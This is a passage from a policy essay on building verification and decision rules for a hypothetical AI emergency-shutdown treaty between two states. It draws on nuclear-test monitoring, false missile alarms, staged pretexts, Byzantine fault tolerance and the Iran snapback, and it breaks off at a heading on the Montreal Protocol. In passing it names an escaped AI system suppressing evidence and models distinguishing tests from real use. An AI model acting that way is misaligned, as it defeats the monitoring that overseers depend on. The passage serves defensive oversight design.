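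Government AI institutes have begun joint testing, mostly among friendly countries. Nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of such institutes in November 2024, and members have since tested models together. They found that small differences in procedure could change the results, which is useful to know before decisions about data centres depend on such tests. China was not among the founders, so the joint testing still has no equivalent of the data centre in Moscow.

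### Data without a verdict

The CTBTO leaves governments to decide whether a country has tested a nuclear weapon. Its data centre marks events that look natural and publishes a number showing how well each event fits agreed criteria, but under the treaty's protocol, final judgements on any event "shall remain the responsibility of States Parties". The staff can therefore serve governments that disagree about what happened, and a government that rejects an accusation can still accept the network.

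A dispute in 2026 shows that rival states can still disagree about whether a nuclear test took place. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that on 6 February an American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of conducting a test on 22 June 2020 and of muffling such tests by setting off the devices in large underground cavities. In hard rock, this can reduce the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 400-tonne test might look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes.

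The same day, the CTBTO (2026) published a statement by its head, Robert Floyd, saying that its network could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more and had not detected "any event consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" at the time in question. China's ambassador in Vienna cited this in his country's defence on 11 February, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). On 17 February, after further questions, Floyd told the media that stations had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, on the morning in question (CTBTO, 2026). The events were far too small to determine their cause from this data alone. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR also found a signal but could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

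Floyd's two statements are consistent, but the first was easier to present as an acquittal. Parties can read a verdict into a monitoring body's words even when it offers none, so the body would do well to publish its detection limits and raw findings together. On-site inspectors might have settled the matter, but the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force.

A shutdown that must begin within hours cannot wait for two governments to agree on what the logs show, so someone else has to decide whether the trigger condition holds. The draft clause gives this decision to three engineers. There is a good case for keeping them out of the organisation that gathers the logs, because a government angry at their finding could then denounce them without cutting off the data.

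### When governments cut off their monitors

The CTBTO depends on host countries for data from the monitoring stations on their territory, as events in Russia showed in 2019. On 8 August an explosion at a military test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five employees of the state nuclear company, who seem to have been working on a nuclear-powered missile. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb 2019) reports that the first Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data two days later. By 13 August only two of the country's seven were sending data, and two more had resumed by 20 August. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that the two that resumed were also sending the data they had missed.

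Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had communication problems. Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov added that sending data was voluntary and that the organisation had no business monitoring weapons development. The timing makes a coincidence hard to believe, though it does not prove that anyone gave an order. Ryabkov also had a legal argument, because the treaty is not in force and the accident was not a nuclear test. China has faced a similar charge. The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* quotes an American report that China frequently blocked data from its stations.

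Late data may still help identify a radioactive release, but they would be useless to A and B, who must decide within four hours. The test-ban system partly makes up for missing stations by using stations in other countries. A and B would have no such backup if every log came from the country under suspicion.

A country can remove inspectors more easily than a worldwide network of sensors. North Korea expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors at the end of 2002, let them return in 2007, and made them leave again in April 2009. Six weeks later it carried out its second nuclear test, which sensors abroad recorded. But those sensors could not detect what was happening inside buildings. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a uranium enrichment plant that it said had 2,000 centrifuges, at the same complex the inspectors had been monitoring. The inspectors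 have not returned, and the agency relies mainly on satellite images. The work of a data centre, like uranium enrichment, happens indoors, so losing inspectors would probably weaken the monitoring of an AI agreement more than it weakened the monitoring of nuclear tests.

### The end of the North Korea panel

In 2024 the United Nations lost a different kind of monitor, a panel of eight experts that had investigated breaches of UN sanctions on North Korea since 2009. The panel always included one expert from each of the Security Council's five permanent members, plus one each from Japan and South Korea (Green, Gowan and Ungar, 2024, *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea*). The experts were supposed to be independent, though diplomats suspected that some answered to their governments. Chinese and Russian experts routinely challenged their colleagues' evidence, and in 2021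 the Chinese expert inserted dissenting footnotes in a report. Most states still accepted the panel's reports as impartial, perhaps partly because the reports had survived those challenges.

The Security Council had to renew the mandate of its expert panel on North Korean sanctions every year. It did so unanimously for 14 years, even after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The panel then began to report on North Korean weapons reaching Russia. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, with 13 members in favour and China abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. Russia's representative accused the panel of printing biased information. South Korea's representative compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught. The panel's mandate ended on 30 April, but the sanctions remained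 in force, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*.

In October 2024 the United States, Japan, South Korea and eight like-minded countries set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, and its second, in October, covered North Korean hacking and remote IT workers. Chinese and Russian experts cannot delay or dilute its reports, so readers may have lost little information.

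The old panel's reports had a different advantage because experts from China and Russia had helped write them. Their governments could dispute a finding but could not easily dismiss the whole document as an enemy's work. Before the new team existed, Green and colleagues predicted that Russia and China would almost certainly reject an outside monitor as untrustworthy, and that other governments and companies might rely on it less. Russia has since called the team illegitimate. If only A's allies staffed the monitoring body, B's ministers could reject its evidence without reading it, which is what an adversary trying to divide A and B would want.

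### What inspectors could check about AI

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors would confirm that a declared model and its outputs came from the work the developer described, confirm that the model passes any tests the agreement requires, account for the use of every known data centre, and check that nobody has hidden others.

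To detect hidden sites, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, because the supply chain for AI chips is narrow. Inspectors could already count chips and install cameras. They might verify the location of future chips by timing their replies to coded messages from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. The method fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key, because a machine elsewhere could then reply in its place.

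At known data centres, inspectors need to compare the computing work an operator declares with the work its chips could have done. Suppose a site has 10,000 AI chips, which can do 7.2 million chip-hours of work in a 30-day month, and the operator declares 6.9 million, leaving 300,000 unexplained. If a forbidden training run needs 5 million chip-hours, the site would need almost 17 months to complete it in the unexplained time. But 17 such sites working together could do it in one month, so inspectors have to add up the gaps across the country. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting a site's outside connections so that it can answer users' questions but cannot efficiently join a training run elsewhere.

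The declarations may be false, so inspectors would rerun randomly chosen pieces of the work. Like the random tests of finished chips, these checks would be more likely to catch widespread cheating than to catch a single false entry. The reruns need a computing cluster that both states trust not to leak the developer's secrets, and nobody has built one.

Testing a model raises the same problem of secrecy. Secure areas on a chip could run test code that both sides have approved, without revealing the model to the tester or other data to either side. Inspectors would also check that the tested files match those in use. B's safety institute would then not be the only judge of B's most valuable company. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could withstand attacks by a determined state, and even a perfectly secure test is of little use if its questions are poor.

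Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone.

| Layer | What it would provide | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records of what each chip did | A supplier may have tampered with the chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, for comparison with the declarations | Engineers still have to develop the taps and the analysis |
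| Power meters and other sensors | An estimate of how much computing took place | Operators may design false workloads to fit |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Success depends on how many know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check it |

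An operator who falsified the chip records would also have to make the power readings match and keep the technicians quiet. This protection is weaker if the monitoring layers share a component. For example, a flaw in a trusted cluster could spoil the analysis of data from both the network taps and the power meters.

The layers that rely on people need little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and they call for pilot programmes and attempts to break the designs. Scher and Thiergart likewise judge that most of the methods they describe need years of research, though they think physical inspections could often substitute for missing technology. A and B could start with inspectors, cameras and protected whistleblowers, if they were willing to let people into their most sensitive buildings.

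Even a complete set of layers would leave a gap in monitoring for this agreement. Baker and colleagues designed their layers to oversee thousands of chips working for several months, but the invented emergency begins on a few hundred servers and may be over in a day. To track every running copy of a model, Scher and Thiergart mainly suggest stopping its files from leaving a guarded data centre, which doesn't help once the files have left. To notice a tenth stray copy, the monitoring body would need ordinary cloud companies to promptly report customers they cannot identify.

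### Choices for States A and B

The CTBTO had a budget of $139 million in 2025 and 340 staff from 92 countries. Its members have frozen the budget in cash terms for 2026 and 2027, although many stations have ageing equipment. The United States pays more than a fifth of the budget, and it cast the only vote against a 2025 UN resolution on the treaty, according to VCDNP (2026), a Vienna research centre. A body funded by two rival states would be more exposed, since either could withdraw half its income. An endowment would protect it, but matching the CTBTO's budget at a 4 percent return would require about $3.5 billion, more than the organisation's total budget since 1997. It would be more realistic for both states to pay five years in advance.

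Staffing involves a trade-off between neutrality and expertise. Under the test-ban treaty, inspection teams may not include nationals of the accusing or the inspected state. States can strike inspectors from the list beforehand, but not once they have been notified of an inspection. If A and B are the two leading AI powers, the nationality rule would exclude many of the people best able to understand the evidence. They could instead follow the North Korea panel and have experts from both sides serve together, with enough members from other countries that neither side can block a report.

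The choice between sharing raw data and sharing verdicts is also harder than it was for seismologists, because server logs may expose customers, military work or the design of a model, while records of ground movements reveal few secrets. A and B could share power readings and traffic volumes in full, and use software that both have inspected to check specific points about the rest, such as whether two programs share code. The three engineers would receive the results and decide whether the trigger condition holds.

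The monitoring body's mandate should continue until both states agree to end it. If it had an expiry date, the state about to be embarrassed by the body's findings would have the strongest reason to let it lapse. Emergency powers do need an expiry date, because the people who hold them may want to keep them. The two states could still review the monitoring body's budget and methods every few years, provided that it keeps collecting data if they deadlock.

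## Protecting the trigger from false, missing and disputed evidence

A monitoring body that both states trust can still receive bad evidence. Anyone who controls what its engineers see can cause or prevent a shutdown without bribing a minister or violating the agreement. They might forge a signal, which causes a false trigger, or suppress a real one, which causes a missed trigger. They might also cast doubt on a real signal, so that the parties are still arguing when the time to act has passed.

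| Attack on the evidence | Who gains | Most exposed design |
|---|---|---|
| Forging a signal | A rival that wants the other side's data centres off, or a government that wants emergency powers | An automatic response that relies on one source |
| Suppressing a signal | A developer or state with an accident to hide, or an escaped AI system | A trigger that needs several conditions at once, or data that only the suspect can supply |
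| Making a true signal look doubtful | Anyone who profits from delay | A panel that must agree before anything happens |

Casting doubt on real evidence is usually the easiest of these attacks, since it needs no access to sensors or logs. It becomes even easier after people discover a forged alarm, because they then have reason to distrust the next real one.

### Nuclear false alarms

Warning systems also fail when nobody is attacking them. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, although the president was not on board. A simulated attack had got into the live system. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, attribute the error to a training tape loaded by mistake,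 while the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) attributes it to test software that reached the live display for reasons nobody could explain.

The response went no further because the command posts also received data directly from satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no missiles. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter that officers noticed anomalies within a minute and ruled out an attack in less than six. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev read about the incident and wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

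A second failure, in June 1980, arose in the messages NORAD used to check its lines to the other command posts. NORAD sent these constantly, in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June a faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, and bomber crews started their engines. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, found that the command posts recognised the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and they differed between command posts. NORAD then changed the messages so that they no longer resembled a warning.

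On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning centre near Moscow received a warning of one American missile and then four more. According to Chatham House, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, checked other satellites in the same network, and their readings matched. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which made him suspicious because the system should not have been able to reach that rating in those conditions. No radar confirmed the launches, and he doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He thought the odds of a real attack were about even and reported a false alarm.

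Forden and colleagues think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. More satellites of the same design could not reliably expose this error, because it came from the way they all observed the Earth. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using a backup satellite in a different orbit, so that at least one satellite would always have a view free of reflections. Petrov may not have been the last barrier, since Soviet policy was probably to wait for stronger evidence than a satellite warning. But he is the clearest case of a person stopping an alarm that the equipment had confirmed.

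On 25 January 1995 Russian radars detected a rocket off Norway that was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. It resembled an American Trident missile, and its path was consistent with a warhead meant to blind the radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but the notice apparently never reached the radar operators. Russian satellites watching the American land-based missile fields detected no launches. Forden and colleagues believe that this persuaded the Russians that no major attack was under way, although the satellites could not rule out missiles launched from submarines.

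The three wrote in 2000 that President Yeltsin had taken part in assessing the alarm, but Podvig has since come to doubt this. In Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), he calls it highly unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and plausible that officials staged the famous scene with the nuclear briefcase the next day. He rates the danger at three out of ten, because the Russian system was not designed to launch anything in response to a single missile.

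Good outcomes can make a warning system look safer than it is. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that the American alarms might have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. This risk applies to A and B because they will be in a political crisis whenever their alarm goes off.

### Two staged incidents

On 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Polish insurgents seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the Polish border, and broadcast a short message in Polish. They left behind the body of Franciszek Honiok, a local man whom the German police had arrested the day before. Alfred Naujocks, who led the raid, later described it in a sworn statement for the Nuremberg trials. Germany invaded Poland on the morning of 1 September. Hitler had told his generals on 22 August that he would provide a pretext and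 that it did not matter whether it was believable. German newspapers reported Gleiwitz and similar incidents, but these did not persuade Britain or France, which declared war on 3 September.

The second incident began on 24 May 2017, when a story on the Qatar News Agency's website quoted the country's emir praising Hamas and calling Iran an "Islamic power". Qatar said it sent alerts within 45 minutes calling the story a hoax, according to The Week's *UAE reportedly arranged hacking of Qatari government sites*. Gulf Times reported that other Gulf states rejected that explanation. On 5 June, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Bahrain cut diplomatic and transport ties with Qatar.

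Blame for the Qatar hack shifted within weeks. On 6 June, American investigators were blaming Russian hackers, according to Snopes (2017). *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval*, in The Independent, reports that by mid-July American intelligence officials were blaming the Emirates. The Emirates' foreign affairs minister denied it, according to DW's *UAE denies Qatar media hack* (2017). Three of the four boycotting states had already withdrawn their ambassadors from Qatar in 2014, so the quarrel was older than the hack. The false quotations gave the four states an occasion to act, and their boycott lasted until January 2021.

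In both cases the forgery helped people who already wanted to act. An advance agreement makes forgery more useful, because it commits even reluctant parties to respond. The Qatar case shows that a prompt and accurate denial does little good if it comes only from the accused, and that finding the culprit can take weeks. A and B would therefore do well to keep the question of guilt out of their trigger, as their draft clause does.

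### A joint finding that took almost five years

On 7 April 2018, an attack killed dozens of people in Douma, a rebel-held town in Syria. Syria and Russia said it was staged. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed Syrian targets a week later. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international treaty body, first reached the site a week after the bombing.

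In March 2019 the OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that the attackers had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. The investigators had no authority to name the culprit. A joint OPCW and United Nations team had once had that authority, but Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in November 2017. In January 2023 a new OPCW team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the chlorine cylinders, but Russia rejected the conclusion. By then, leaked documents and objections from two former inspectors had given sceptics more to cite, although an OPCW inquiry found that the two had lacked access to much of the evidence.

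Technical work and the fighting around the site account for some of the delay. But keeping alternative explanations in circulation and removing the team that could have chosen between them was enough to slow a joint finding, even without proof that the attack was staged. States that were already convinced acted without waiting, and the finding came too late to persuade the others.

### How often an alarm is right

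Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if real emergencies are rare. Suppose that one emergency occurs every 1,000 months. A detector catches 95 percent of emergencies and sounds falsely in 1 percent of ordinary months. Over 1,000 months it gives 0.95 true alarms on average and 999 × 0.01, or about 10, false ones. The chance that a given alarm is real is therefore

0.95 / (0.95 + 9.99) ≈ 9 percent.

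The base rate, meaning how often real emergencies occur, matters as much as the quality of the detector. If emergencies were ten times as common, about half of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Nuclear warning had an even lower base rate. From January 1979 to June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and equipment changes, and 147 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms led to a higher-level conference, but none came from an attack. Two came from NORAD's own errors, one from a falling piece of a rocket, and one from a Soviet training launch.

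A second detector helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first's. Both will then give a false alarm in only 0.01 percent of ordinary months, and when both sound, they are right 90 percent of the time. But if a shared cause, such as faulty software, makes both give a false alarm in 0.5 percent of ordinary months, a joint alarm is right only 15 percent of the time.

| What starts the response | Right when it sounds | Emergencies missed | Sources to corrupt to fake an alarm | Sources to corrupt to silence one |
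|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9 percent | 5 percent | 1 | 1 |
| Either of two | 5 percent | 0.3 percent | 1 | 2 |
| Both of two, independent | 90 percent | 10 percent | 2 | 1 |
| Both of two, with shared causes | 15 percent | 10 percent | 1, if it feeds both | 1 |
| Any two of three, independent | 77 percent | 0.7 percent | 2 | 2 |

Requiring both detectors to agree nearly doubles the share of emergencies missed, from 5 percent to almost 10, and lets an adversary block the response by silencing just one of them. Requiring two of three detectors is a better compromise. In general, if a response needs *k* of *n* sources, an adversary must corrupt *k* sources to fake an alarm and *n* − *k* + 1 to block a real one.

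These percentages can guide how automatic a response should be. Under the invented costs used earlier, pausing a single data centre for an hour required 2 percent, so one detector is enough. The day-long shutdown required 25 percent, which two independent detectors would meet but two with shared causes would not. The draft clause's three engineers should not count as three detectors, because they all read the same logs.

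The calculation describes accidents. An adversary will look for the component that all the detectors share, and will choose the month.

### Agreeing on evidence when somebody is lying

Suppose the monitoring body reports ten affected sites to A, and B then tells A that the body reported only three to B. Either B is lying or the body has told the two states different things. A receives the same messages in both cases, so it cannot tell which is true.

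Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, studied this difficulty as a story about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. They wanted every loyal general to follow the same order, and to follow the commander's order if the commander was loyal. They proved that if messages are unsigned, *n* parties can achieve this despite *f* liars only if

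n ≥ 3f + 1.

Coping with one liar therefore takes four parties, counting the monitoring body, and coping with two takes seven. With three states, A, B and C, each can repeat to the other two what the body told it. If B lies about the message, A and C each hold two honest reports against one false one, so the majority is correct. If the body told each state something different, all three still end up with the same three reports and can reach the same decision by applying the same rule. Fewer parties are not enough. If six could cope with two liars, three could cope with one by each playing the part of two, but three parties cannot cope with one liar.

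The result changes if reports carry signatures that nobody can forge and everyone can check. A can then show B the body's signed report of ten sites. If the body has also signed a different number, the two reports expose the contradiction. Lamport and colleagues showed that, with such signatures, honest parties can agree on what to do however many others are lying.

Lamport and colleagues' proof assumes that messages arrive and that a missing message can be detected. The generals also need a default order for when no message comes, which in the paper is "retreat". The equivalent for A and B would be to carry on as normal, which would reward whoever withheld the data. The proof guarantees only that everyone uses the same evidence. If a sensor is wrong, the honest parties will agree on the wrong answer, so they recommend several separate sensors for any important reading.

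### Defending the evidence

A and B should look for sources of evidence that would fail for different reasons. Server logs, power meters and reports from network companies are more independent than three sets of logs from machines running the same software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testing the suspect model adds less evidence than it seems to.

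Rivals also need to trust evidence that nothing is wrong. In 1998 American analysts considered sending Russia filtered data from American warning satellites, at a cost of about $5 million over five years. Forden and colleagues point out that Russian leaders might not believe the data during a surprise attack. A joint centre where each side could watch the other's screens looked more promising, and the two countries tried a version over New Year 2000, when they feared computer failures. Engineers from A and B could likewise sit together and compare live readings with the summaries that reach their governments.

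Each meter and server should sign and date its records as it creates them, and send copies to both states at once. The signature shows that nobody has altered the record since, but not that the meter was reading correctly. The engineers should sign their findings too, so that none of them can tell the two governments different things. Governments need similar methods to authenticate their messages to each other.

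If data stop arriving, as they did from Russian stations after the Nyonoksa explosion, the system should raise a separate alarm. But if silence alone started a shutdown, anyone who could cut a cable could cause one. It would be safer to inspect the site within the hour, and to cut its outside links if inspectors cannot get in. The regular signal that shows a line is working should look nothing like an emergency message, as NORAD learned in 1980.

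A short, reversible first step gives the two states time to check the evidence. The American bomber crews who started their engines could be ready to escape an attack without coming any closer to launching one. But such a step also needs a way to stop it. On 3 June 1980 an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. A and B could first cut a suspect site's network links for one hour. The links would then return automatically unless the engineers extended the cut. A forger could still cause repeated interruptions, so the two states should investigate every false alarm and publish its cause.

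Finally, disputes need a deadline. Under the draft clause, there is no shutdown unless the engineers make a finding within four hours, so a party that opposes a shutdown has an incentive to keep raising questions. The clause could require an objector to identify a specific record and say what is wrong with it. If such an objection was still unresolved after four hours, the listed data centres would keep their power but lose their outside links for another six hours while the engineers finished. This would be expensive if the alarm was false, but it would remove most of the benefit of stalling.

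### Signs that somebody is tampering

Some of the signs that gave away the nuclear false alarms would also help engineers to notice a deliberate attack. They should look more closely when:

- a summary reports an emergency but the instruments behind it show nothing
- the two governments receive different figures from the same source
- the events follow no order that a real escape would produce
- a reading is more certain than the equipment should allow
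- data stop just before or after something suspicious happens
- a detailed accusation appears before anyone has had time to examine the logs
- objections change whenever somebody answers them

All of these can have innocent causes, but an adversary could also plant them so that the engineers dismiss a true alarm as a forgery. Hart and Goldwater had a similar worry about 1980. Some confusion followed the discovery that the data were wrong, and they asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack that began during it. If the engineers find a sign of tampering, they should therefore check other sources while the first reversible step stays in force and the deadline keeps running.

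## Writing treaty clauses that a single party cannot block

Sound evidence is of little use if one party can stop the others from acting on it. Suppose five states belong to an emergency agreement. Each recognises a real emergency with probability 0.8, mistakes a harmless event for one with probability 0.02, and judges independently of the others. If a response needs *k* votes, the chance of getting them is

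P = Σ C(5, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)⁵⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = 5

where *p* is 0.8 in a real emergency and 0.02 in a false one, and C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* states out of five.

| Votes needed | Real emergencies that get a response | False ones that do | Real ones, if one state always refuses | False ones, if one state always votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9 percent | 1 in 10 | 99.8 percent | All |
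| 2 | 99 percent | 1 in 260 | 97 percent | 1 in 13 |
| 3 | 94 percent | 1 in 13,000 | 82 percent | 1 in 430 |
| 4 | 74 percent | 1 in 1.3 million | 41 percent | 1 in 32,000 |
| 5 | 33 percent | 1 in 300 million | None | 1 in 6 million |

If all five states must agree, the group responds to only 33 percent of real emergencies. If any one state can start the response, the group almost never misses a real emergency, but it also responds to 9.6 percent of false ones. If three of the five must agree, the group responds to 94 percent of real emergencies and to fewer than one in 10,000 false ones. Requiring unanimity instead of three votes prevents mistakes that were already rare and eliminates almost two thirds of the correct responses. The three-vote rule also works fairly well if an adversary controls one state.

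As with detectors, these figures hold only if the states err independently, which is unlikely if they read the same logs or if one adversary has misled several of them.

States A and B have a harder problem because there are only two of them. They respond to 64 percent of real emergencies if both must agree and 96 percent if either can act alone, but acting alone also means responding to one false emergency in 25. Any rule between these two requires a third judge. With two votes out of three required, they would respond to 90 percent of real emergencies and about one false emergency in 840, which is a reason to keep the third-country engineer in their draft clause.

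Drafters can also reverse the default, so that the response goes ahead unless enough parties vote to stop it. If all five states in a treaty vote for or against, requiring three votes to stop the response gives the same result as requiring three to approve it. The rules differ when a state abstains, stays away or cannot decide, as several may in an emergency that lasts a day. Under the reversed default, such a state counts towards the response.

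### The Iran snapback

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the terms. But most UN Security Council decisions need nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, so Russia or China could have blocked a new sanctions resolution.

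Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, avoided this with a reversed default that diplomats call "snapback". The Council would vote on whether to *keep the sanctions lifted*, and they would return if that vote failed. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), from an independent group that follows the Council, sets out the steps:

1. A participant in the deal that sees "significant non-performance" takes the matter to a joint commission, which has up to 35 days to settle it.
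2. If that fails, the participant can notify the Security Council, which starts a 30-day clock.
3. If no member has proposed a resolution to continue the relief within ten days, the Council's president must propose one and put it to a vote.
4. If the Council has not adopted such a resolution by the end of the 30 days, the old sanctions return without any further decision.

A veto could now only help to bring the sanctions back, so Russia and China could not use theirs to protect Iran.

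The first attempt to use the clause failed. President Trump had taken the United States out of the deal in May 2018, but on 20 August 2020 his government notified the Council that Iran was in breach. It argued, in a document that the United Nations (2020) circulated, that Resolution 2231 gave the United States by name a fixed right to start snapback, and that leaving a non-binding political deal could not change the resolution's text. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members, all except the United States and the Dominican Republic, wrote to reject this, according to Security Council Report's *Status Update since our August Forecast* (2020). Indonesia's ambassador, who was president that month, said that he could take no further action without consensus. Niger, which held the presidency in September, took the same position, according to The Jakarta Post's *New UN council president stands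 by dismissal of US sanctions move* (2020).

The Council therefore never held the vote. The United States declared the sanctions restored when the 30 days ran out, but hardly any other government acted on this, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. Because nobody could veto the effect of a valid notice, the other members denied that this one was valid.

By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent purity, although the deal allowed only 3.67 percent. After Israeli and American strikes on its nuclear sites in June, it suspended cooperation with international inspectors. On 28 August Britain, France and Germany notified the Council, saying that Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was over 40 times the agreed limit. They had little time left because the clause was due to expire on 18 October and Russia would take over the Council's presidency at the start of that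 month. The three countries offered to extend the arrangement if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its most highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but the two sides did not agree.

South Korea, which held the presidency, introduced the compulsory draft on 8 September. On 19 September four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against, and two abstained, including South Korea. Russia and China then asked for a vote on their August draft, which would have extended the deal and the resolution by six months. Security Council Report notes that other members objected because the draft required nothing from Iran in return. It failed on 26 September, with every member voting as it had a week earlier, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned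 on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

Neither draft came close to nine votes, so no permanent member needed to veto either one. The nine states that voted against relief had enough votes to pass new sanctions under the ordinary rule, but Russia or China would have vetoed them, so the reversed default decided the outcome.

### Whether the sanctions lawfully returned

Russia and China say the sanctions never came back. Russia's ambassador argued in *Explanation of Vote by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia following the UNSC Vote* that a party that breaks an agreement loses the right to use the agreement's tools, a principle lawyers call "clean hands". He said the Europeans had failed to deliver the economic benefits they had promised Iran and had unlawfully reimposed national sanctions in October 2023. He voted for continued relief but said this did not mean Russia accepted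 the procedure.

Russia also objected that the Europeans had not completed the joint commission stage, which they had started in January 2020 and then suspended. A document that the United Nations (2025) circulated likewise treats referral by a participant as the starting point. If the notice was invalid for either reason, Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, all the sanctions ended permanently, and the Council no longer has a role in Iran's nuclear programme.

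Britain, France, Germany and most other Council members hold that the notice was valid. Those three countries never left the deal, and the resolution asks only that a participant notify the Council of a breach it considers significant. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains that, on this view, only the paragraphs that suspended the sanctions have expired. Britain told the Council in June 2026 that six earlier resolutions were back in force, according to a United Nations transcript.

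The Europeans seem to have the stronger argument about clean hands, because the procedure depends on what the notifying state believes and does not require that state to have complied itself. The complaint about the joint commission is harder to dismiss, since the deal did make the commission an earlier stage. No court has ruled on either objection. The Europeans were also in an awkward position, because in 2020 they had helped to reject an American notice on the ground that the United States had lost its standing to send one.

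### Legal effect and compliance

Even if the sanctions are legally binding, a state that rejects them can still make them harder to enforce. The restored resolutions brought back a sanctions committee and a panel of experts to monitor compliance. But the reversed default did not extend to enforcement, because the committee decides by consensus and any member can block its decisions.

Russia and China used the committee's consensus rule throughout the following year. They blocked an American request to update the list of sanctioned people and companies, and they rejected all eight experts the UN's staff proposed for the panel. The dispute also kept Council members from agreeing on a chair for the committee. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) describes how Russia and China also blocked a report on the committee's first nine months, which Colombia drafted as Council president in June 2026.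 They could not stop the Council from discussing the subject, because agenda votes are procedural and permanent members cannot veto them. In March 2026 the Council put the committee on its agenda by 11 votes to 2, but it had no agreed report to discuss.

The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* notes that the panel has a fixed term, unlike the committee. On 17 September 2026, nine days before the panel's mandate expired, Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension that had 11 votes in favour. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that the panel had never had any members. Western governments may set up a monitoring team outside the United Nations, as they did after Russia ended the North Korea panel. The United States said it would now concentrate on appointing a chair and updating the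 sanctions list, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Both steps need the same consensus.

The sanctions still had some practical effect. In those nine months the committee received 13 requests to exempt assets from the freeze and objected to none. Governments would have had no reason to ask if they thought the sanctions were void. Each time, Russia and China wrote that they did not recognise the committee and were not bound. In an editorial published by its broadcaster, VOA, the US government accuses Russia of breaching the restored resolutions by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. Snapback also did not bring inspectors back to verify Iran's most highly enriched uranium. The war that began with American and Israeli strikes in February 2026 makes it impossible to tell what the sanctions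 alone would have achieved.

A clause that overrides a veto is most useful for actions that the willing parties can carry out by themselves. A bank in Frankfurt can freeze an Iranian account even if Russia objects, but only Russia can stop Russian arms sales. Similarly, if State B loses a vote, State A can block network traffic from B's data centres but cannot cut their power. When the response needs the outvoted party's own engineers, the clause mainly makes refusal an open breach of the treaty, which may bring penalties but will not stop the software immediately.

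### The Montreal Protocol's double majority

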